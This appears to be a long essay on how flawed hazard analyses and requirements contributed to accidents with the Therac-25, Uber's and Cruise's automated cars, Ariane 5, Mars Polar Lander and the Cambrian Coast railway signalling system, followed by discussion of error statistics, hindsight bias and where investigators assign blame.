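On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up and corrected the entry within the eight seconds the machine took to set its bending magnets. The program checked for corrections only during the first part of that time, so it kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.

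The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, which then indicated an underdose, and the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

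A different programming error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program used a counter to record whether it still had to check the turntable. Any number except zero meant that it did. The program added one to the counter on each of its several hundred passes, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

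In both cases the computer carried out its instructions correctly, a possibility AECL's third assumption did not account for. Leveson and Turner do not give a unit for AECL's probabilities, but 4 in a billion, whether per hour or per treatment, is hard to reconcile with two wrong-mode accidents at one clinic in three weeks.

The Therac-20 provides the best evidence that the missing interlocks mattered, because its software contained the same error as the one in Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that the centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain corrections triggered the error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and the machine only shut down.

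AECL left out software again when it investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, but could not reproduce the fault. They changed the switch system and some of the software that read it, then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have reached this figure by combining the failure probabilities of the switch and other interlocks, which would have ignored programming errors. When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns that winter, the hospital's physicist did not suspect the machine, partly because of AECL's figure.

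After the accidents, AECL had to produce a new safety analysis, which assumed a software failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour for every type of error. In the sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. If the 1983 figures were also per hour, the new rate was 10 million times the old rate for selecting the wrong energy.

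AECL also hired a consultant, who inspected the code and found no faulty paths in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy. But the code was so complex that the inspection could not give much confidence in them. AECL therefore protected both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer, a step it could justify without knowing how often the software would fail.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents only on a software error. Poor management and poor software engineering also contributed, and fixing each error as it appeared did not make the machine safe. They also point out that, unlike most computer-related accidents, these involved coding errors.

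The mistake in the analysis was more basic than either coding error. Adding "software gives a wrong command" to the fault tree would have been enough to show how little protected the patient from such a command. The analyst did not need to predict the failure on the 256th pass, which nobody could have expected of an analyst in 1983.

An analyst today could still overestimate the protection that hardware backups provide. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the backups that remain. If one software error can both issue a dangerous command and disable the backup, an "and" joining those two failures in the fault tree is misleading.

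### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV testing Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also reconstructs what the software did.

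The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then usually gave the object a goal, such as continuing along its lane, and combined the goal with the object's previous positions to predict its path. If that path crossed the car's, the system changed its plan.

Uber's engineers had not designed the system to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. But whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also assigned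 no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

Each of these rules was manageable alone, but together they meant that if the system had trouble classifying a person walking steadily across the road, the software could repeatedly start over as if it had detected a new object.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
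| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
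| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The safety driver takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away. For the next four seconds, the system did not predict that she would enter the car's path, although she was walking towards it.

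The NTSB explains the misclassification in two slightly inconsistent ways. In one passage, it states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, it instead treats classification as difficult for any automated car, and lists the missing goal and the lost history as separate problems. The second explanation fits the design better, since the system chose a goal only after classifying an object.

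### One second without braking

The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity, or changing the braking force too abruptly. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the system did not alert the driver when this delay began.

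If the danger remained after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Uber introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for something that isn't there can cause an accident. Other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded since September 2016, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but objected that Uber had removed protection by combining the delay with a decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable.

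Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize between commands if both systems sent one. Switching off Volvo's system avoided these conflicts but left even more to the safety driver.

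Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference in this crash. The system could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its limit, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, braking at once under those limits would have reduced the speed at which it hit the woman from 39 mph to the low to middle 30s. The system lost more time earlier, because it failed to predict that she would keep walking.

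### Was the pedestrian foreseeable?

In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, which applies the Swiss cheese model to the fatal Tempe crash, Appicharla (2024) warns that people who know the outcome exaggerate what others should have anticipated. But the evidence against Uber does not depend on hindsight, because the company was already preparing its drivers for this hazard before the crash.

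Uber trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while testing, and Uber's cars had travelled the route of the crash about 50,000 times. So people at Uber knew about the hazard, but the company relied on drivers to handle it and made no specific provision for it in the software.

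This could have been deliberate, since a trained driver is a reasonable way to cover some of the gaps in an experimental system. But someone then had to check whether the driver could detect and respond to the danger in time, particularly when the software gave no warning. Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of its system's known limitations.

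Uber changed the software after the crash. The new version could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it used an object's earlier positions even after reclassifying it. It no longer suppressed braking, and it would brake to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on.

When Uber replayed the Tempe data with software from September 2018, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

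Both companies were testing their own products on a crash they already knew about, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Protection against this hazard was therefore available and had been fitted to this car at the factory.

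### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (Hill, 2024, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). She was injured but survived.

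Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the accident. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the two collided. But when the car then hit the pedestrian itself, it classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

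Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent traced this to three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and calculated its own position incorrectly.

Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions. After a minor side impact, a car that stays in its lane blocks traffic and may be hit again. A human driver would usually move to the edge of the road, but would first check for anyone who might be hurt. Cruise's software could start pulling over without first locating the person the car had just hit.

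In Leveson's terms, the missing constraint was that after hitting a person, the car must not move until it has confirmed that the person is clear of it. The imaginary infusion pump had a similar fault. Its supposedly safe response was to stop.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company's description of the defect: the car might try to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Cruise said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path, and that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

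Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units and estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect, as one would expect from a design error. The NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies the component as the collision detection subsystem, but its entry for the cause is only "NR". The reports therefore describe what the software could do wrong but not how Cruise came to approve it.

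The two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned also leave this uncertain. Koopman (2024) describes them as a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly about who knew and said what, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, Quinn Emanuel did not examine Cruise's safety processes because it considered engineers better qualified to do so. So outsiders have better evidence of the car's errors than of what Cruise's analysts had considered beforehand.

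Perhaps nobody at Cruise had thought about a person under the car. Or perhaps the engineers had, and relied on the software to recognise such a collision and make an emergency stop. In the second case, they identified the hazard but overestimated how well the car could sense it.

Cruise's accident involved an error of analysis, even though the car's sensors also failed to locate the pedestrian. A car is likely to lose track of someone in a collision, since a person on the ground may be too close or too low for the sensors. A design that permits movement after a collision has to allow for that uncertainty. The car had tracked a pedestrian moments earlier, so not knowing where she was should have been a reason to stay still.

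### Where a reviewer could have found the omissions

AECL openly excluded a whole class of causes. A reviewer who read the list of assumptions could have asked which of the machine's protections relied on software, and would have found that most of the important ones did. The very low probabilities made this question less likely because they gave the impression that AECL had analysed the computer thoroughly, although probabilities in a fault tree apply only to the causes that the analysts included.

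Uber left jaywalking out of its software's rules, although it was foreseeable. A reviewer who looked only at those rules would have found reasonable goals for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, and no sign that one was missing. Comparing the software with the training course and the drivers' experience could have exposed the gap. More test drives would not necessarily have done so, because if an attentive driver brakes for every jaywalker, the trips end safely and the software's weakness can look like a minor inconvenience.

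At Cruise, the dangerous action was pulling over, which the design treated as safe. Such an action is easy to miss because it appears in an analysis as the response to a hazard. Applying STPA to the "pull over" command might have led analysts to consider a pedestrian trapped under the car, but they would still have had to imagine that case or learn from someone who had dealt with road accidents that people can end up under cars.

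The omissions also call for different remedies. An independent interlock can protect patients from programming errors that nobody has found, so AECL did not need a complete list of them. Uber could add jaywalkers to its software, but its engineers would always miss other situations, so it also needed a general protection, such as braking for anything in the car's path even if the system could not identify it. Cruise's engineers had to work out when it was safe for the car to pull over, when it was safe to stay put, and what the car should do if it could not tell. A rule never to move could be dangerous too, because a car that stops on a railway crossing may need to leave at once.

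## How do requirements become wrong when a system is reused or changed?

Engineers often reuse software, requirements and safety documents that have worked well before. But an analysis is valid only under the conditions it was written for, and those can change while the documents stay the same. Boeing, for example, kept its hazard rating for MCAS after letting the function move the stabilizer four times as far. Inquiries into three failures that injured no one, involving a rocket, a Mars lander and a Welsh railway, found errors that arose when work passed from one project, document or team to another.

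### Ariane 5: an assumption from a slower rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou, French Guiana, on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). The system has its own computer, and its software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

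Before launch, the unit has to establish which way is down and which way is north, a process called alignment. The calculation is valid only while the rocket is standing still, but the software continued it for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. If a countdown on an earlier Ariane stopped in the last few seconds, this feature let the launch team restart it without repeating the whole alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

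During alignment, the software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded that limit, and the resulting conversion error shut down the unit's computer.

The engineers had examined every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They could protect a variable by adding code to handle an excessive value, but they also had to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 percent. They protected four of the variables and left three, including horizontal bias, unprotected, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

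On Ariane 4, horizontal bias stayed within the limit because the rocket did not build up enough horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds to exceed it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

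The original analysis was not sound, even though its conclusion was true of Ariane 4. According to the board, the designers had never fully understood what values horizontal bias could take after lift-off. Each successful flight made their conclusion look better supported than it was.

### Why the backup failed as well

Ariane 5 carried two inertial units so one could take over if the other failed. Both had the same hardware and software and measured the same motion. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

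The specification required the processor to stop after any such error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, since a second unit would probably still be working, but not for a design error that both units shared. Two working computers shut down because of a number that had served no purpose since lift-off, when they could have continued to send their best estimates. Lions blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. AI checks can have the same weakness as the paired units if they share the blind spots of the model that wrote the analysis.

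The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 would encounter, but testing did not reveal the problem. Nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, which were not in its specification. This could have been done on the ground, using a turntable to simulate the rocket's rotation and artificial signals to replace the accelerometers' output.

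The engineers also simulated complete flights. They had planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that the test electronics could not produce precise enough signals, and that only a model could simulate failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but objected that a system test must also show that the whole system works for its particular use. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

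### Mars Polar Lander: the missing sentence

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided against transmitting data during the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, lists seven plausible causes. The board found compelling evidence for one, premature engine shutdown, but had no flight data to confirm it.

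The lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect touchdown. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement could make the sensors briefly give a false touchdown signal.

The system requirements, which covered the lander as a whole, protected against such false signals. The software was to read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, which kept the processor's workload constant. It was not to use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a height the engineers later changed to 40 metres. When they wrote the more detailed software requirements, they included the instructions for reading the sensors but left out the sentence about when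 to start using the data.

The software could not stop the engines until the lander reached an altitude of 40 metres, but it had been storing touchdown signals since before the legs unfolded. If a sensor signalled touchdown in two consecutive readings, the software marked that leg as having landed and kept the mark after the signal ended. At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signals had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed the check, and the stored mark triggered the shutdown.

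In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), said the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when its engines stopped and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a false signal that lasted 20 milliseconds or more would always appear in two of them. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, under Mars-like conditions. The false signals lasted between 7 and 27 milliseconds, and in each test at least one leg's signal lasted more than 20. Casani called it almost certain that at least one leg on Mars Polar Lander had produced a false touchdown signal that the software accepted. The team for the 2001 lander corrected the error with one line of code that reset the mark.

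Including the missing sentence might not have prevented the error. It gave a height but no reason, so a programmer who had never heard of the false signals could have decided that the software complied because it did not act on the readings before 40 metres. An instruction to ignore any touchdown signal caused by the legs unfolding would have been harder to misread and would have given the testers something specific to check. The testers based their tests on the software requirements, so leaving the sentence out also meant that they did not test for it.

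### How the error survived the tests

In June 1997, a test of the legs showed the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team met to review the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, and did not consider the signals.

A year later, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, which could have exposed the error. But the software received no signals from the sensors, which were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing. The engineers corrected the wiring and confirmed that the sensors responded when technicians pushed up on the footpads, but they did not unfold the legs again. In another test, they simulated a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it. This gave them some confidence in the code, although they had not tried a signal that came and went.

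The last opportunity came after NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. JPL assembled more than 50 experts, who drew up a fault tree for the lander's descent. JPL's report confirms that the tree included the right hazard, a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software. The experts relied on this account of what the software was supposed to do and had no further concerns.

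Engineers discovered the error by accident after the loss. While testing the 2001 lander, one of them pressed the button that simulated touchdown, but did so too early. The engineer let go and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

The project had little spare money or staff time for catching such mistakes. NASA wanted the lander for about half the cost of its previous one, Mars Pathfinder. Many key technical areas each depended on one person, and much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week. JPL judged that these conditions led to a breakdown in communication between groups. The touchdown error is consistent with that, because the people who tested the legs had information that the people who wrote the software needed.

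### The Cambrian Coast line: a check that shared the fault

On a conventional British railway, signs beside the track mark a temporary speed restriction, and magnets between the rails set off a warning in the driver's cab. The Cambrian lines in Wales have used radio instead since 2011, when they became the pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). A control centre sends speed limits to each train, where the driver sees them on a screen and onboard equipment enforces them. Drivers also read about restrictions in weekly notices, but the system's safety does not depend on their remembering them.

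On October 20, 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line without receiving any temporary speed restrictions. There should have been seven, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. The fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the screen. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the incident to a computer restart the night before.

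Signallers entered temporary speed restrictions at a terminal connected to a server. The server passed them to a second computer, the radio block centre, which sent instructions to the trains. The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but it lost the temporary ones and had to get them from the server again. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a precaution when it detected certain conflicts.

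The European specification required train speed management to meet the highest of four safety integrity levels, which allows about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The server met only the second level. Its designer, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers to make up the difference. After a restart, they had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before clicking a button to let trains run again.

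This check was useful only if the screen showed the restrictions the radio block centre held. But Ansaldo had designed one part of the server's program, known as the Operation thread, both to send the restrictions to the radio block centre and to update the screen. On the night of the restart, the thread had stopped. The radio block centre received no restrictions, while the screen still showed the old ones, marked in green as correctly loaded. The button that should have stayed locked was also available. The signallers followed their procedure and had no indication that anything was wrong.

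A corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. RAIB could not confirm this, because engineers had deleted the database and overwritten a log while restoring the service. But Ansaldo's engineers reproduced the failure by stopping the thread on a replica of the system, and they found no other fault that matched the evidence.

### What the safety documents left out

Ansaldo's hazard log listed the risk that the server would fail to apply or display the correct restrictions. It also included a safety requirement that the screen always match the data in the server and the radio block centre. The system and software requirements also included an up-to-date display. But none of these requirements explicitly required the information on the screen to travel by a different path from the restrictions.

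Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain developed the software from them. RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably did not know that separate paths were needed. Ansaldo cited validation test 27 as evidence that the display was reliable, but that test would not have revealed a display that had stopped updating. The investigators could not establish why the hazard analysis had missed the shared thread.

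The approval process had another weakness. European standards provide for a product safety case, a documented argument that a reusable product meets its safety target under stated conditions. Ansaldo was developing the same server for a French high-speed line, but the client, the railway company SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case. For the Cambrian lines, Ansaldo wrote that the French version met its safety requirements, without mentioning that its design was unfinished, and then analysed the differences between the two versions.

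Ansaldo later changed the French system so that its radio block centre kept temporary restrictions through a restart. It did so because track maintenance staff, who managed the restrictions in France from a different building, would otherwise have had to check them every time the signallers' computer restarted. The change also happened to remove the hazard. Ansaldo could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines, even after they were in service, but thought it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

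The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the gap. It raised an objection in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French product. It closed the objection after Ansaldo sent it SNCF's review of the French system. Network Rail, which owns the line, also reviewed the documents, but RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements rigorously.

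Ansaldo's successor, Hitachi STS, told the investigators that a product safety case would have been impossible because the server used commercially available hardware and software. RAIB maintained that following the process rigorously would probably have exposed the flaw. This may be optimistic, because Ansaldo would have written the safety case and its engineers did not realise that the two functions shared a thread. The safety case would have helped only if somebody had used it to examine the server's internal workings.

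After the incident, staff at the control centre had to enter all restrictions by hand after a restart and send a test train to verify them. They later switched to a second restart and a check against a separate data log. RAIB recommended a technical solution that would not depend on such procedures. In March 2024, more than six years after the incident, Stewart (2024) reported for the rail regulator that this recommendation was closed.

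### What a change review would have had to ask

Reviewers of Ariane 5's software needed to ask how large horizontal bias could become in the first 40 seconds of the new rocket's flight. Engineers could have answered this before launch from the predicted trajectory. But reviewers who looked only at software changes would have had little reason to ask, because the software had hardly changed. They needed to start from the differences between the rockets and check which old assumptions those differences affected. The assumption about horizontal bias was hard to find because the source code did not directly refer to any justification for leaving the variable unprotected.

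A reviewer who knew nothing about the variable could still have asked why the alignment software was running after lift-off. Lions conceded that such design errors are not easy to detect and that reviews had dealt with thousands of other problems. Even so, the question was reasonable in the early 1990s, and the correct answer would have been that Ariane 5 did not need the software after lift-off.

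For Mars Polar Lander, somebody could have compared the two sets of requirements and checked that every sentence in the first had a counterpart in the second. This was clerical work and reasonable to expect in the 1990s. To be sure of catching the error, the reviewer also had to ask what the sensors might signal before the lander reached 40 metres, and whether the software would store that signal. From June 1997, the first answer was available from the leg test and the second from the code. The project already held meetings where people could have compared these answers, but it needed to invite the sensor engineer.

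On the Cambrian lines, the assessor or Network Rail could have asked, without reading any code, whether the signallers' screen would show that an upload had failed. Ansaldo should have asked this anyway, because the standards of the time already required designers to look for single points of failure. It was harder to ask whether the French system had changed since Ansaldo cited it as evidence, because that change came after the Cambrian approval. Somebody would have had to keep following the French project after their own was finished, and to question Ansaldo's explanation that the Cambrian lines did not need the change because the signallers checked the screen.

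## How far can these accidents be blamed on the analysis and not the operator?

Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander had nobody on board who could have stepped in. Uber's test car had a safety driver and each 737 MAX had two pilots, and official investigators have held that these people could have prevented the deaths. Measuring how often the earlier analytic errors occur helps in judging how much they matter, but showing that one of them caused a particular accident is a separate problem.

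### What the counts found

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analyses 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed and assigns each a primary cause. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 15 incidents, or 44 percent. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for another 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent.

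FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of all control system failures are built in before operation begins, but 34 cases are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of failures due to specification could be anywhere between about 29 and 61 percent. HSE instead chose case studies of obvious, preventable defects for a booklet meant to raise awareness. Clear specification mistakes may be overrepresented because they make good lessons. The analysis also dates from the booklet's first edition, in 1995.

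Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, two NASA planetary missions. Testers caught all of them in time, during integration and system testing, but each could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake more likely.

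In about half the cases (52 percent for Voyager, 47 percent for Galileo), the software performed a function wrongly. The main human mistake behind these faults, and behind missing operations and wrong limits, was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a missing requirement. Faults at the interfaces between components mostly came from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, as with Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors.

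Lutz also had a comparison group, which HSE's booklet lacks. In the same two projects, errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase. If the project teams had simply been bad at writing requirements, requirements errors should have made up an equal share of both groups.

None of these errors caused an accident, however. The sample leaves out mistakes that reviewers caught earlier and mistakes that the tests missed. Tests based on a faulty requirement don't reveal the fault, so the sample probably understates how common requirements errors are among accidents.

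In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, examines 55 failures in use between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams worked on the list over two years and answered a set of yes-or-no questions about each incident. They judged that added code could have averted 22 of the incidents, or 40 percent, which Prokop attributes to unanticipated situations and missing requirements. Only six incidents began with a wrong command from an operator or a faulty procedure.

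Prokop acknowledges that categorizing the incidents was subjective and relied on hindsight, and leaves for later study why people wrote each program as they did. The result also changes with the sample. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), an earlier version with 47 incidents, put the share at 36 percent.

Some of the codings are debatable. The NASA teams classed Ariane 5 as a programming error and answered no to the question about adding code, although extra code to protect the horizontal bias variable would have saved the rocket. With 55 incidents, changing one answer moves the total by almost two percentage points.

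Prokop also doubts that missing code is always a sign of poor requirements work. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. A requirement could have covered the date line, but Prokop suggests that a test under realistic flight conditions might have been a better way to find the problem.

A more basic limitation is that all three counts include only accidents that involved a fault in a control system or its software. The same is true of *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, a data set of 73 deadly accidents from 1978 to 2014 in which software was a crucial contributing factor. All of them leave out accidents such as a pilot flying a working airplane into a hill. Operators therefore seem less often at fault in these lists than they would in a sample of all accidents, and nobody can use the lists to work out what share of accidents begins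 in the analysis. The lists do give investigators good reason to read the requirements whenever software has done something dangerous.

### The trouble with knowing the outcome

In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone who reads a hazard analysis after an accident is subject to the same hindsight bias. They notice the wrong entry and give less attention to the entries that were right and the other problems the reviewers were dealing with that month.

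The best protection against hindsight is to count only what people knew at the time or could have found out with ordinary effort. Several of the errors in the earlier cases still look avoidable by that standard. Uber was training its drivers with dummies that played jaywalkers. The Mars Polar Lander project had recorded the false signals from the legs two and a half years before the landing. Boeing's engineers had discussed repeated MCAS activations and set them aside. The Cambrian lines case is less clear because the necessary knowledge was probably split between two teams.

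People can also overcorrect for hindsight. The NASA teams counted the 737 MAX among nine "unknown-unknowns", cases in which the project team had done everything it should have and was still surprised. That classification is hard to reconcile with the record, since Boeing knew about both the hazard and the occasional sensor failures. Connecting them would have required only a fault tree and some simulator time.

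### Where the investigator stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. Leveson argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that there is no basis for picking one event in the chain as the root cause and labelling the rest contributory. Investigators tend to pick an event that is familiar, departs from a standard, or is politically acceptable. Often they pick the first event, working backwards, that somebody knows how to fix. A draft NASA procedure defined the root cause in nearly this way, as the first act or omission along the chain that policy, practice or individual compliance could have controlled.

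Operators are a convenient place to stop tracing the causes of an accident. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's explanation that it is difficult to continue "through" a human. Investigators can trace a broken valve to its manufacturer, but to explain why a pilot pressed the wrong switch, they need to know what the pilot was thinking, and they can't ask if the pilot died.

A 1994 accident shows how much blame can depend on tracing events back one more step. Two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In the official chain of events, the helicopter pilots had not changed to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone, which looks like a serious mistake. But an independent account found that they were following orders, because the operation's commander had made an exception for helicopters to deal with a different safety concern.

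Leveson also reviewed several aerospace accidents that involved software and found that, in most of the official reports, investigators stopped once they had assigned blame, usually to the operators. They did not ask why the requirements had specified unsafe behaviour or why nobody had noticed. In a related paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson notes that investigators implicated the software in several reports but never examined how its developers had come to make the error. Official findings are therefore a poor guide to how often the analysis was at fault.

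The same argument applies to blaming the analysis. A wrong entry in a hazard assessment is also a familiar kind of event that departs from good practice and has a known remedy. Someone who stops at Boeing's "major" rating could have gone on to the FAA guidance that made the rating acceptable, or to the commercial wish to spare pilots simulator training. Blaming the analysis instead of the operator is arbitrary without a reason for stopping there.

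### Objections from the critics of Swiss cheese

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown the 737 as an airline pilot, objects to shifting blame from operators to managers or designers. He argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, because they choose which leads to follow. Tracing an accident to someone further up the organisation can repeat the old habit of accusing a person of missing what now looks obvious, though it may feel more enlightened than blaming the pilot.

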